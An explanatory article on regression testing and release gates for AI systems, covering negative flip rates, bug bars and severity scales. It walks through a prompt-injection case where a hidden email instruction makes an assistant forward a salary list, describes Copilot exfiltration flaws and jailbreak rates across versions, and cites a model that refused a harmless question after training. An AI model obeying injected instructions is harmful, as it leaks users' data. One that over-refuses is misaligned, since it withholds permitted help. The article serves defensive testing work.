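# Regression testing as a release gate for AI systems

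## What are regression tests and release gates for AI systems?

Regression testing means rerunning a stored set of tests after every change to a piece of software to check whether the change broke something that used to work. A release gate is a checkpoint where a new version must meet criteria the team wrote down beforehand before it can go out to users. Software engineers have used both for decades. AI developers, especially those working on large language models and products that use them, have adopted both and often combine them, releasing a new version only if it passes the regression tests and has no serious known failures left unresolved.

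### Regression testing in ordinary software

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong weekday for 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a programmer corrects the faulty line. Somebody who edits the same code next year may not know why the line was written that way and may bring the bug back. So the programmer also writes a short test that checks whether the program gives "Tuesday" for 29 February 2028. The test fails on the old version and passes on the repaired one, and it then runs automatically after every edit.

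The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, have a formal rule that a bug does not count as fixed until someone has added a test that would expose it. Over the years, this rule has led them to add thousands of tests. Programmers run a selection of tests that takes a few minutes before they submit a change. Before a release, all the main test collections have to pass on several platforms, which is about the simplest form of release gate.

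ISTQB (2018), the international board that certifies software testers, defines a regression as a degradation in quality due to a change. More concretely, a regression in an AI system is a behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and is no longer acceptable in a later one. The regression suite is the stored set of tests for detecting regressions. The baseline is the version now in use, and the candidate is the version the team proposes to replace it with.

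The international testing standard's definition, which the testing company imbus reprints in its glossary entry *regression testing*, covers changes to the software's operating environment as well as to the program itself. This matters a good deal for AI products, whose makers often rent the most important component from someone else.

### What changes when the software contains a language model

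Ordinary testing assumes that a program behaves the same way every time and that the right answer is known. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that machine learning breaks both assumptions. The way developers change a model makes testing harder still.

A language model will usually give different answers to the same question, because the software normally picks each next word partly at random. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore treats each attempt at a test as one trial among several. In its example, a system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so one pass is weak evidence that a fix works. Defending against attacks is harder still, because an attack that works only once in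 ten tries remains a threat when the attacker can send ten emails. The number of trials needed to reach a verdict has to be worked out statistically.

Some tasks have one correct answer, such as finding the weekday of a date, but others, such as summarizing an email, have many acceptable ones. Anthropic describes three ways to grade an output: ordinary code, a language model that applies written criteria (a judge model), and people. Code is cheap to run and consistent but tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A judge model can grade free text, but its grades also vary, and someone has to check them against human grades. Even a careful test can give the wrong result. In one exercise, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer.

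The programmer who corrected the calendar edited one line and could look up which other parts of the program use it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together, and researchers can at best partly trace which weights produce a given behaviour. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails may also make it worse at following a document that the user asked it to follow. Nobody can reliably work out from the training run what else it might have broken, so the case for rerunning old tests is stronger for a language model than for the calendar program.

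### The model and the application

Most people use a model only through an application, which combines the model with standing instructions, documents, tools and filters. A failure can start in any of these parts.

A software company (the product team) builds an email assistant on a language model that it rents from another company (the provider). This example is invented, but it resembles several real products. The assistant can read a user's inbox, search the user's files and send mail. A user asks it to summarise the new messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to find the company's salary list and forward it to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and shows the user a tidy summary of the messages.

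Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as a single block of text, with no reliable mark of which instructions the model should follow.

| Part | In the email assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that produce the text and choose the actions | The provider, through training. The product team can usually switch to another version, and can retrain the model only if the provider offers that or publishes the weights |
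| Instructions | Standing text that precedes every request and describes the task and its limits | The product team |
| Retrieved documents | Emails and files that the software adds to the request | The product team decides what to fetch, but users and outside senders write the contents |
| Tools | Searching files, sending mail | The product team, and often the customer's administrator, who sets permissions |
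| Filters | Checks on incoming text and outgoing actions | The product team. The provider may run its own as well |

The row on retrieved documents is the awkward one. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model.

Zhou sorts the parts a product team controls into layers: filters and policy checks, the software that assembles the prompt and fetches documents, and the surrounding product with its interface and logs. Each test should target the layer most directly responsible for the risk, though failures do cross between layers.

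An experiment in *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the parts around the model. It deliberately introduced a regression by removing key safety constraints from the instructions of an application that handles tickets. On two sets of tickets, with a sample of 60 from each, the pass rate on policy checks fell by 0.97 and 0.93, from nearly every ticket passing to almost none. The gate blocked both versions, as any working gate should after such a large drop. A subtler change to how the application routed tickets lowered the policy pass rate by only 0.08 and 0.02, and the gate blocked those versions too. However, a fall of 0.02 in a sample of 60 is about one ticket, so the gate might not block that version on a second run.

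Because the provider and the product team control different parts of the assistant, they can also test different things. The provider can retrain the model but cannot test it with every customer's instructions and tools. The product team can test the whole assistant, though it usually cannot change the model's weights. A new model version from the provider can also change the assistant's behaviour when the product team's code has not changed, a risk that Zhou lists under instability. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. Similarly, when Anthropic evaluates an "agent", a model that uses tools over many steps, it evaluates the model and the software around it together.

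### The life of a finding

Suppose that the product team's red team discovers the salary-list problem before a thief does. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In a real case, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, leak confidential data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers, at the security company Cato Networks, used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

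Discoveries also come from customers, outside researchers and actual attacks. For example, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their human readers.

A finding is a confirmed and recorded failure or vulnerability, whatever its origin. To turn a report into a finding, someone on the product team has to send the same message to a test account repeatedly, record the exact model version, instructions and tools, and count how often the attack succeeds. If the assistant forwards the list in four tries out of ten, the attack success rate is 40%. That rate means little unless the team also states what counted as success (here, that the list was sent outside the company).

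Next the team gives the finding a severity, usually critical, high, medium or low. It rates this one high because a stranger obtains a private document without the user having to click anything. People can reasonably disagree about severity. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked another Copilot leak critical but scored it 6.5 on the industry's ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

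The fix can go into any part of the application. The provider might train the model to resist hidden instructions. The product team might strip invisible text from incoming mail, or require the user's approval before anything goes to an outside address. An approval step has the advantage of not depending on the model's judgement, though users will find it tiresome.

Fixing a flaw in a deployed AI system can take months. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that let a single email make the assistant send out internal data. Researchers reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the three newer flaws were reported between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and patched between 17 September and 15 November. Neither account identifies any data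 theft through these flaws.

After the fix, the team sends the original message again several times to see whether the failure recurs. Testers call this confirmation testing, and imbus' *The software testing technical terms* lists it separately from regression testing, which checks whether the change broke anything else. The email assistant needs both. If it now refuses to forward anything, it will pass the retest but be useless, so the team also checks that it still forwards a document when the user asks. Anthropic more generally advises testing cases where a behaviour should occur as well as those where it should not.

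The attack then becomes a permanent test. The team stores a mailbox containing the hidden instruction, a fake salary list, the user's request for a summary, and a condition for passing. The condition checks what the assistant did rather than what it wrote, because the assistant could send an email and not mention it in the summary. Rerunning a stored attack unchanged against a new version is called replay. Even a small suite is useful at the start, and Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It expects a system to pass nearly 100% of its regression tests, whereas tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate.

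Some months later, the provider offers a better model. The product team builds a candidate around it, changes nothing else, and runs the suite on both baseline and candidate. Under a common rule, no finding rated critical or high may remain open at release. If the hidden message works again, the candidate has a regression, so the team reopens the finding and holds back the release. Alternatively, a named person can grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision to release despite the open finding. Zhou wants organisations to decide in advance which results block a release and which only call for further review, because otherwise even well-designed tests may change nothing.

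Many gates consider more than a list of findings. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for an application in which several AI agents work together. The gate scores five dimensions and combines checks on the content of answers with signals from the running system, such as response time. In the paper's case study, evidence coverage identified severe regressions better than the other measures. The study covers only one application, and the authors call for replication elsewhere.

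A flaw can go through all of these stages and related flaws can still appear later. Researchers from the team that discovered EchoLeak found the 2026 Copilot flaws more than a year afterward. They described the weakness as familiar, since the assistant still could not reliably tell untrusted content from a legitimate instruction. It is doubtful that this was a regression in the strict sense. The newer attacks sent data out by other routes, including documents that Copilot generated and its code-execution tool, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Punto Informatico reports that the original email worked again. A test suite that replayed only that email might well have passed the whole time.

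## Why do failures that were fixed come back?

A fixed failure can come back because a later change undid the repair, which is called a regression. For example, an email assistant might start forwarding salary lists again after the provider retrains the model or a colleague rewrites the instructions. Sometimes a failure comes back even though nothing has changed, because the original fix was incomplete. It blocked only the message that somebody reported, and a slightly different message still causes the failure on the version that passed the retest. A team can respond to a regression by looking for the change that caused it or going back to the baseline, but after an incomplete fix there is no good version to go back to.

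### Training for one aim shifts other behaviour

The cause most specific to language models is that different behaviours share the same weights. Training the assistant's model to write better summaries can also change how it treats a hidden instruction, unless the developers add a safeguard for the old behaviour.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, measured this for preference training, in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that people prefer. They further trained Mistral 7B, a small model with published weights, on four collections of preferences, using two common methods. PPO scores the model's own answers with a separate "reward model", while DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 20% and 54% of the answers were worse after training than before, depending on the method and the data.

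Those percentages probably overstate the number of regressions, because an answer that became slightly less good counts as worse even if a user would still accept it. The judges also disagreed a lot. For one combination of method and data, the reward model rated 56% of answers as worse, GPT-4 Turbo 40% and Llama 3 24%.

In one example, someone asks the model, "What are the toughest questions in the world?" Before the training, it lists some. Afterwards, it avoids a direct answer because it has learned to be careful with dangerous questions and treats this one as dangerous.

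Developers can limit the damage. Zhu and colleagues' own method checks, for each training example, whether the new version has become worse than the old one, and adds a penalty only in that case:

total loss = preference loss + γ × (1 if the new version is worse, otherwise 0) × distance from the old version

The "loss" is the number that training minimizes, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only where the model has gotten worse, so it doesn't affect improvements. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the share that had gotten worse fell in all eight combinations of method and data, but it still ranged from 16% to 32%.

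Refusals are also vulnerable to training that has nothing to do with safety. A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and before that it answers them much as it answers anything else. Further training on harmless material can wear the habit away, as Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024). Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, cite a later paper by Xie, Song and Luo that describes an attack using only ten harmless examples. A product team that fine-tunes its model (trains it a little further) on a few thousand old support emails may not know that it has changed the refusals, and so may see no reason to retest them.

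Ordinary abilities can also get worse. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression test for models that write Python code. It runs code from the current model and a proposed replacement, then compares correctness, errors, style and speed. Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased Python syntax errors by up to 12%. Merging a coding model's weights with those of a general-purpose model made correctness worse by up to 18%. These are the worst results from many comparisons, and some merges helped. Readability and ease of maintenance stayed fairly stable throughout, so a team short of time would do better to test correctness, errors and speed first.

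### Cheaper versions and new kinds of input

Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, usually by storing each weight with fewer digits. A compressed model can fail on cases that the original passed, even if their average scores are the same, but the people who compress it may not think of this as changing its behaviour. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used the developers' own compressed versions for most of the open-weight models in its experiment, because earlier research had found that such versions score about as well as the originals on tests of whether code works. Those scores are very weak evidence about refusals, so a compressed model should go through the regression suite like any other candidate.

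A team that wants to save money may instead switch to the provider's smaller model, which is a separate model rather than a compressed copy. Abbassi and colleagues found that code from GPT-4o-mini did up to 80% worse on running time than code from GPT-4o. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured security by the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and is secure. In 13 of 22 comparisons between a large model and a smaller one from the same family, they found no significant difference. The smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro when each model had one attempt per task.

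A fixed failure can also come back when the system starts accepting a new kind of input. Suppose the email assistant becomes able to read screenshots. A stranger can now put the hidden instruction in a picture, where a filter that removes invisible text from emails can't remove it. The stored test still passes because it contains only text.

Ford and colleagues wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, half with images and half with text alone, and paired each image prompt with a text-only counterpart. According to their summary table, the attack success rate for image prompts rose from 9% on GPT-4o to 27% on GPT-5, while the rate for text prompts fell from 30% to 26%. A test suite containing only text attacks would have shown a small improvement. However, the paper's results section contradicts the table, giving GPT-4o's rate for text prompts as about 4%. If the 4% figure is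 correct, both rates rose, and the weakness had little to do with images.

### Changes around the model

The ticket-handling application described earlier, whose policy checks collapsed when researchers removed the safety constraints from its instructions, is an extreme case. Real edits tend to look more harmless. For example, users of the email assistant might complain about having to approve every outgoing message, and a product manager might respond by adding the line "Complete the request without unnecessary questions," thinking of it as a change to the assistant's tone. If the fix for the salary-list attack relied on the model asking for approval, the new line may have undone that fix.

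A tool can also prevent a failure without anyone noticing. Santos de Moura and colleagues asked the same models to write code in different languages to check the digital signature on a login token. Among the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The researchers traced the difference to the Python library, which requires the programmer to name a signing method before it decodes a token, so almost every Python program named one. A team that replaced this library with a more permissive one could bring the weakness back without changing the model.

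The documents an assistant reads can change without a release. For example, the company might connect the assistant to a shared folder where suppliers upload files. If the team's filter cleans incoming emails but not uploaded files, the old attack can work again through an uploaded file. The assistant has then regressed even though nobody changed the filter.

The provider can make changes without the product team knowing. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. The models had become better in some respects and worse in others. Many providers let customers stay on a dated version, which helps, but they eventually retire old versions and may also change their filters separately from the model. A team that tests only when it edits its own code will miss these changes.

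### Fixes that were too narrow

Incomplete fixes are easy to make because a finding usually comes as a single example. The quickest repair fixes only that example, so the retest passes and the team closes the finding.

The Copilot flaws described earlier are a documented case of a bypass. As far as public reports show, Microsoft's first repair still blocked the original route when researchers got data out by other routes, but it had not fixed the underlying weakness.

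Attacks on models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested Anthropic's models with thousands of harmful requests. Requests in one of several well-known disguises succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. When a second language model kept rewording the same harmful requests in response to the target's replies, the rates rose to 8.5% and 5.0%. Developers seem to have taught their models to recognise particular disguises much better than the requests underneath, although rewording also gives the attacker several tries at each request.

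Sometimes a weakness does go away and then return. Code with an "eval injection" weakness lets an outsider's input run as part of the program. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing such code, and that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had started again. They do not know whether Google worked on this weakness deliberately, but the effect on a developer who relied on the older model is the same either way.

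### Why a better average can hide broken cases

Suppose the product team has 500 test cases. The baseline passes 450 and the candidate passes 455, so the pass rate rises from 90% to 91%. The table shows what happened to the individual cases.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 435 | 15 | 450 |
| Baseline fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

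The 15 cases that used to pass and now fail are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the cases that the baseline handled correctly:

negative flip rate = 15 / 450 = 3.3%

The change in the average depends only on the difference between gains and losses, here (20 − 15) / 500, or one percentage point. A candidate that gained five cases and lost none would have the same average, as would one that gained 50 and lost 45. If the salary-list attack is among the 15 losses, the new version has a serious regression even though its average is higher. Some of the 15 may be due to chance, which the team has to rule out before it blames the update.

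Not everyone divides by the same number. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2021 for image classifiers, divided by all the cases, which here gives 15 / 500, or 3.0%. The two versions give similar results when the baseline passes nearly everything, as it should on a regression suite, but they differ widely when the baseline is weak.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a kind of update that many product teams face. A team often takes a general model from someone else and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for its own task. When the general model changes, the team has to retrain the adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues retrained adapters for several updates, including the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found that some cases that had worked before broke even though the training procedure for each task stayed the same.

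They also argued that counting negative flips misses some of the changes that annoy users. Someone who knows that the assistant always confuses two clients can work around it. If the new version makes a different mistake, the workaround stops working, but this isn't a negative flip because the answer was wrong both before and after the update. They therefore proposed a second measure that includes changes from one wrong answer to another. For summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong, they compared quality scores before and after the update.

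Their remedy was to train the new adapter using both the old and new models. When the adapter predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns from the new model, and when it predicts incorrectly, it learns from the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, with the largest reduction on a language-understanding task after the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. As with FlipGuard, many broken cases remain even in the best result.

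### How many cases do real updates break?

Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures for more recent models. They studied five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and treated a much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. They made each model always choose its most likely next word, so that the same question always produced the same answer. The flips in their results therefore reflect differences between two versions under that setting, not random variation between runs.

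| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
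| MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test, and every one of them had negative flips. In the most striking case, Mistral's new version failed 248 of the 449 harder mathematics problems that the old version had solved, even though average accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

These figures don't show that an update usually breaks a quarter of what worked. On GPQA, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of the old model's correct answers were presumably lucky, so losing them is little evidence that the update destroyed an ability. Mistral's 55.2% is high partly because the old model solved few problems. The same 248 flips are about 5% of all 5,000 problems. The HumanEval figures rest on only 10 to 17 flips per update.

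A baseline model nearly always passes its regression suite, so the Qwen 2.5 row of the school mathematics test is probably a better guide to what a team should expect. Qwen 2.5 solved 1,196 of the 1,319 problems, and Qwen 3 failed 31 of those 1,196, or 2.6%. This is one update on one kind of task, and a 2.6% failure rate would still be far too high for a list of known security failures.

Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs that might predict which cases will flip, so that a team could test only those. Some signs come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for instance by measuring how differently they rate the same text. The researchers scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken case as riskier than a randomly chosen unbroken one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

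The new model's confidence was a good sign on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, but on HumanEval its scores ranged from 0.80 for one update to 0.42 for another, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the versions helped more often with code and the harder mathematics, though the best sign still varied between updates. No sign worked for every task and update, and combining several rarely did better than choosing the best one.

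Another shortcut is to retest only the cases that the old model found difficult. This works reasonably well for multiple-choice questions but is less reliable on HumanEval, where the old model's low confidence scored between 0.44 and 0.64 as a predictor of which cases would break. The cases that break there are often ones the old model handled without apparent trouble.

These scores also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right. The team knows this for a stored test, but not for a new question from a user. Without that knowledge, the confidence score on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they report, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

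A product team that rents its model could not compute most of these signs, because they require access to the model's internals, which providers seldom offer. Rerunning the whole suite is simpler. Sheng and Lu changed only the model and leave changes to instructions and surrounding software for later research.

### How often does safety get worse between versions?

Nobody can give a reliable percentage, because researchers have followed only a small number of versions and define a safety failure in different ways. The studies do show that safety sometimes gets worse, including in the newest models from leading companies.

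Franco's study, the most recent on attacks, tested all three models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. Each request was used in two kinds of attack, for a total of 15,652 attempts on each model. One-shot persuasion presents the request in a more acceptable light, while repeated rewriting adapts it to the target's replies. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

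| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of repeated rewriting, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success of one-shot persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, did worse than both. Much of Fable 5's advantage against repeated rewriting came from not replying. When Franco counted only the attempts that received a reply, the three models were fairly close. But against persuasion, the gap remained among the prompts that each model answered.

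The comparison has a serious problem, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a different attacker model, the first no longer being the strongest available. A better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco gives two reasons to think that this doesn't explain the whole gap. First, the success rate on child-safety requests under repeated rewriting fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. Second, the gap appears for persuasion but not for rewriting. The second argument is weaker than Franco claims, since the rate for rewriting also rose, from 9.74% to 12.07%. Franco has not attacked Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which would settle the matter. For now it is reasonable to believe that Fable 5.1 resists persuasion less well than Fable 5, but unwise to rely on the 8.19% figure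 for how much less.

Fable 5 does best under every voting rule. The ranking of the other two models depends on how many votes are required. If two out of five are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Franco tested the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product would have, so the rates in real use should be lower.

Ford and colleagues gave their 726 prompts to four models and later to the models' successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the answers were. The attack success rate rose from 19% on GPT-4o to 27% on GPT-5, and from 9% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two of Mistral's Pixtral models, and from 39% to 34% between two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper also contains a conflicting set of figures, which shows an even larger rise for GPT and Claude.

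Part of the rise may come from a change that users wanted. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often, and a model that answers more questions has more opportunities to say something harmful. The raters also changed between the two rounds, from a group of 17 to a group of 12, and people differ in what they call mildly harmful. Even so, a product team that tested the older model and then upgraded would have had more harmful answers to deal with.

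The evidence on code is more encouraging overall. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive generations from each. They had every model write 100 solutions to each of 119 tasks, then tested the resulting 380,800 programs for function and security. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first generation did. However, every family still produced some code that worked but was insecure. For the newest large models, between 13% and 28% of single attempts worked but failed the security test.

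Despite that general improvement, some weaknesses came back or appeared for the first time. OpenAI's newest models sometimes wrote C code that reads beyond the end of a block of memory, a mistake GPT-4o had never made in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) among the newest models, although its predecessor had almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely.

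The researchers found the reason for one of these regressions by reading the code. For several tasks that involve searching a text, older models wrote a plain search, which is crude but safe. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that lets the user enter a search pattern with special symbols, and an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the computer busy almost indefinitely. The weakness comes from this added capability, and a developer who checked only whether the search worked would have preferred the newer code.

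In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about attacks. They tried 11 published attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success rates generally fell as the models got newer, particularly within the same family. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the harmful question. The automated judge they used for this agreed with human labels on about 95% of 330 answers, much better than most of the judges they compared it with.

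Their stricter definition may explain some of the disagreement with Ford and colleagues, who counted any harmful content. A model could give fewer complete harmful answers and still make more mildly harmful remarks. The choice of attacks probably matters too, because developers can train their models against published methods. Franco likewise found that well-known disguises hardly ever work any more. However, Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make the models harder to attack. Newer models may well resist old attacks better on average, but a team cannot assume that this is true of the update it is about to install.

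## Which findings block a release, and what counts as fixed?

Nearly every update breaks something, so a gate that allowed no failures would block almost every release. A team therefore has to decide which failures are bad enough to block one. The common rule is that no critical or high finding may remain open. Security engineers applied this rule to ordinary software before today's language models existed. A well-documented version is the "bug bar" in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of practices that Microsoft has required its developers to follow since 2004.

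### The bug bar

A bug bar is a limit on severity that a team sets at the start of a project. In *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, Microsoft (2010) gives the example of allowing no known vulnerabilities rated "critical" or "important" at release. ("Important" is roughly what others call "high.") The developers propose the limit, and a security adviser from outside their team approves it and may make it stricter. Microsoft says nobody should relax it after that, because developers are unlikely to understand a limit that keeps changing.

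Microsoft adopted the bug bar because its earlier method, DREAD, gave inconsistent results. Whoever reported a bug scored it from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, people affected and ease of discovery, then averaged the scores. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives an invented example in which a developer and a tester rate the same flaw, which lets an attacker read and alter a database through an administration page. The developer thinks that an attack would take an expert and that few people use the page, so his average is 3.8. The tester knows that tools on the internet automate the attack and that those few people are administrators, so her average is 10. They give the same reason for their damage scores, but he chooses 5 and she chooses 10. The company fixes the flaw before release if the tester finds it first,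 but may well ship the product with it if the developer does.

The bug bar replaces the average with a table. The person filing the bug chooses the kind of harm, says whether it affects a server or one user's computer, and picks the description that fits best. The table then gives the severity. For example, a bug that lets an attacker run their own code on a server is critical if the attacker can be anonymous and important if they must log in first. In Sullivan's set-up for Microsoft's bug-tracking software, staff can raise a severity above the table's rating but cannot lower it.

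Sullivan also describes a stricter limit than the SDL guide's, under which Microsoft's own teams had to fix every security bug rated above "low", however close the release date was. The exact level probably matters less than choosing it before seeing test results, because a team that knows its results will be tempted to set a level they pass.

Microsoft has since extended the idea to AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the bug bar for flaws in machine learning, and Microsoft followed it with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Microsoft (2026) has also argued that security requirements for AI must be flexible because the systems are, and has warned against treating the requirements as a checklist. This is hard to reconcile with a severity limit that never changes. A team could do both by fixing the limit and letting developers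 choose how to meet it, though Microsoft does not say in the post whether its own teams work this way.

### Three scales for AI findings

The rule is only as good as the ratings it depends on, and teams can choose among several scales.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the ten-point scale on which Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about the Copilot leak described earlier. Scores depend on how an attacker reaches a flaw, for example whether the attack needs an account or a user's help, and on the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Version 4.0 has separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to the systems connected to it, which suits an assistant that can reach a company's files and mail. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

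Microsoft's current classification for AI systems uses a table like the bug bar's. Microsoft wrote it to sort the reports it receives, but a product team could use it in a gate. It rates prompt injection by the result. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, is rated critical if the user doesn't have to do anything and important if the user has to click something. Attacks that reconstruct records from a model's training data are rated by the data's sensitivity, from low for public data to important for confidential data. Getting an application to reveal its system prompt does not count as a vulnerability.

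The newest of the three comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS (2026), starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. OWASP argues that a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

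An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- whether it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether plain language controls those tools
- how much it relies on its surroundings
- how unpredictable it is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers
- whether it can change identity
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

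The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.0 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong.

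### Rating the salary-list finding

The product team rated the salary-list finding high severity. Under Microsoft's classification, it is critical if asking for a summary does not count as user interaction. It seems that such requests usually don't count, since Infosecurity Magazine called the similar Copilot flaws "zero-click".

For OWASP's score, suppose the CVSS score is 7.1. The assistant scores 1 each for acting without approval, for letting plain language control its tools, and for unpredictability, since the attack works in four tries out of ten. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its patchy logs and its short memory, and 0 for each of the other three factors, which makes a total of 5.

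uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.4

final score = (7.1 + 1.4) × 1.0 = 8.5

That is high, so the finding blocks the release under either scale. The scales give different results once the team requires the user to approve outgoing mail. The assistant no longer acts alone, so the sum of its factors falls to 4, and the team can also claim a lower mitigation factor. The attack still works if a busy user approves the message without reading it.

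| Version of the assistant | Microsoft | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Sends mail without asking | Critical | 8.5 (high) |
| Asks first, counted as partial protection | Important | 6.8 (medium) |
| Asks first, counted as strong protection | Important | 5.5 (medium) |

With the approval step in place, a gate that stops releases with critical or high findings would still block this one under Microsoft's scale but allow it under OWASP's. Microsoft's table lowers the rating by one level because the attack now needs a click. Microsoft's classification for Windows treats warnings similarly and explicitly excludes how likely users are to click through them.

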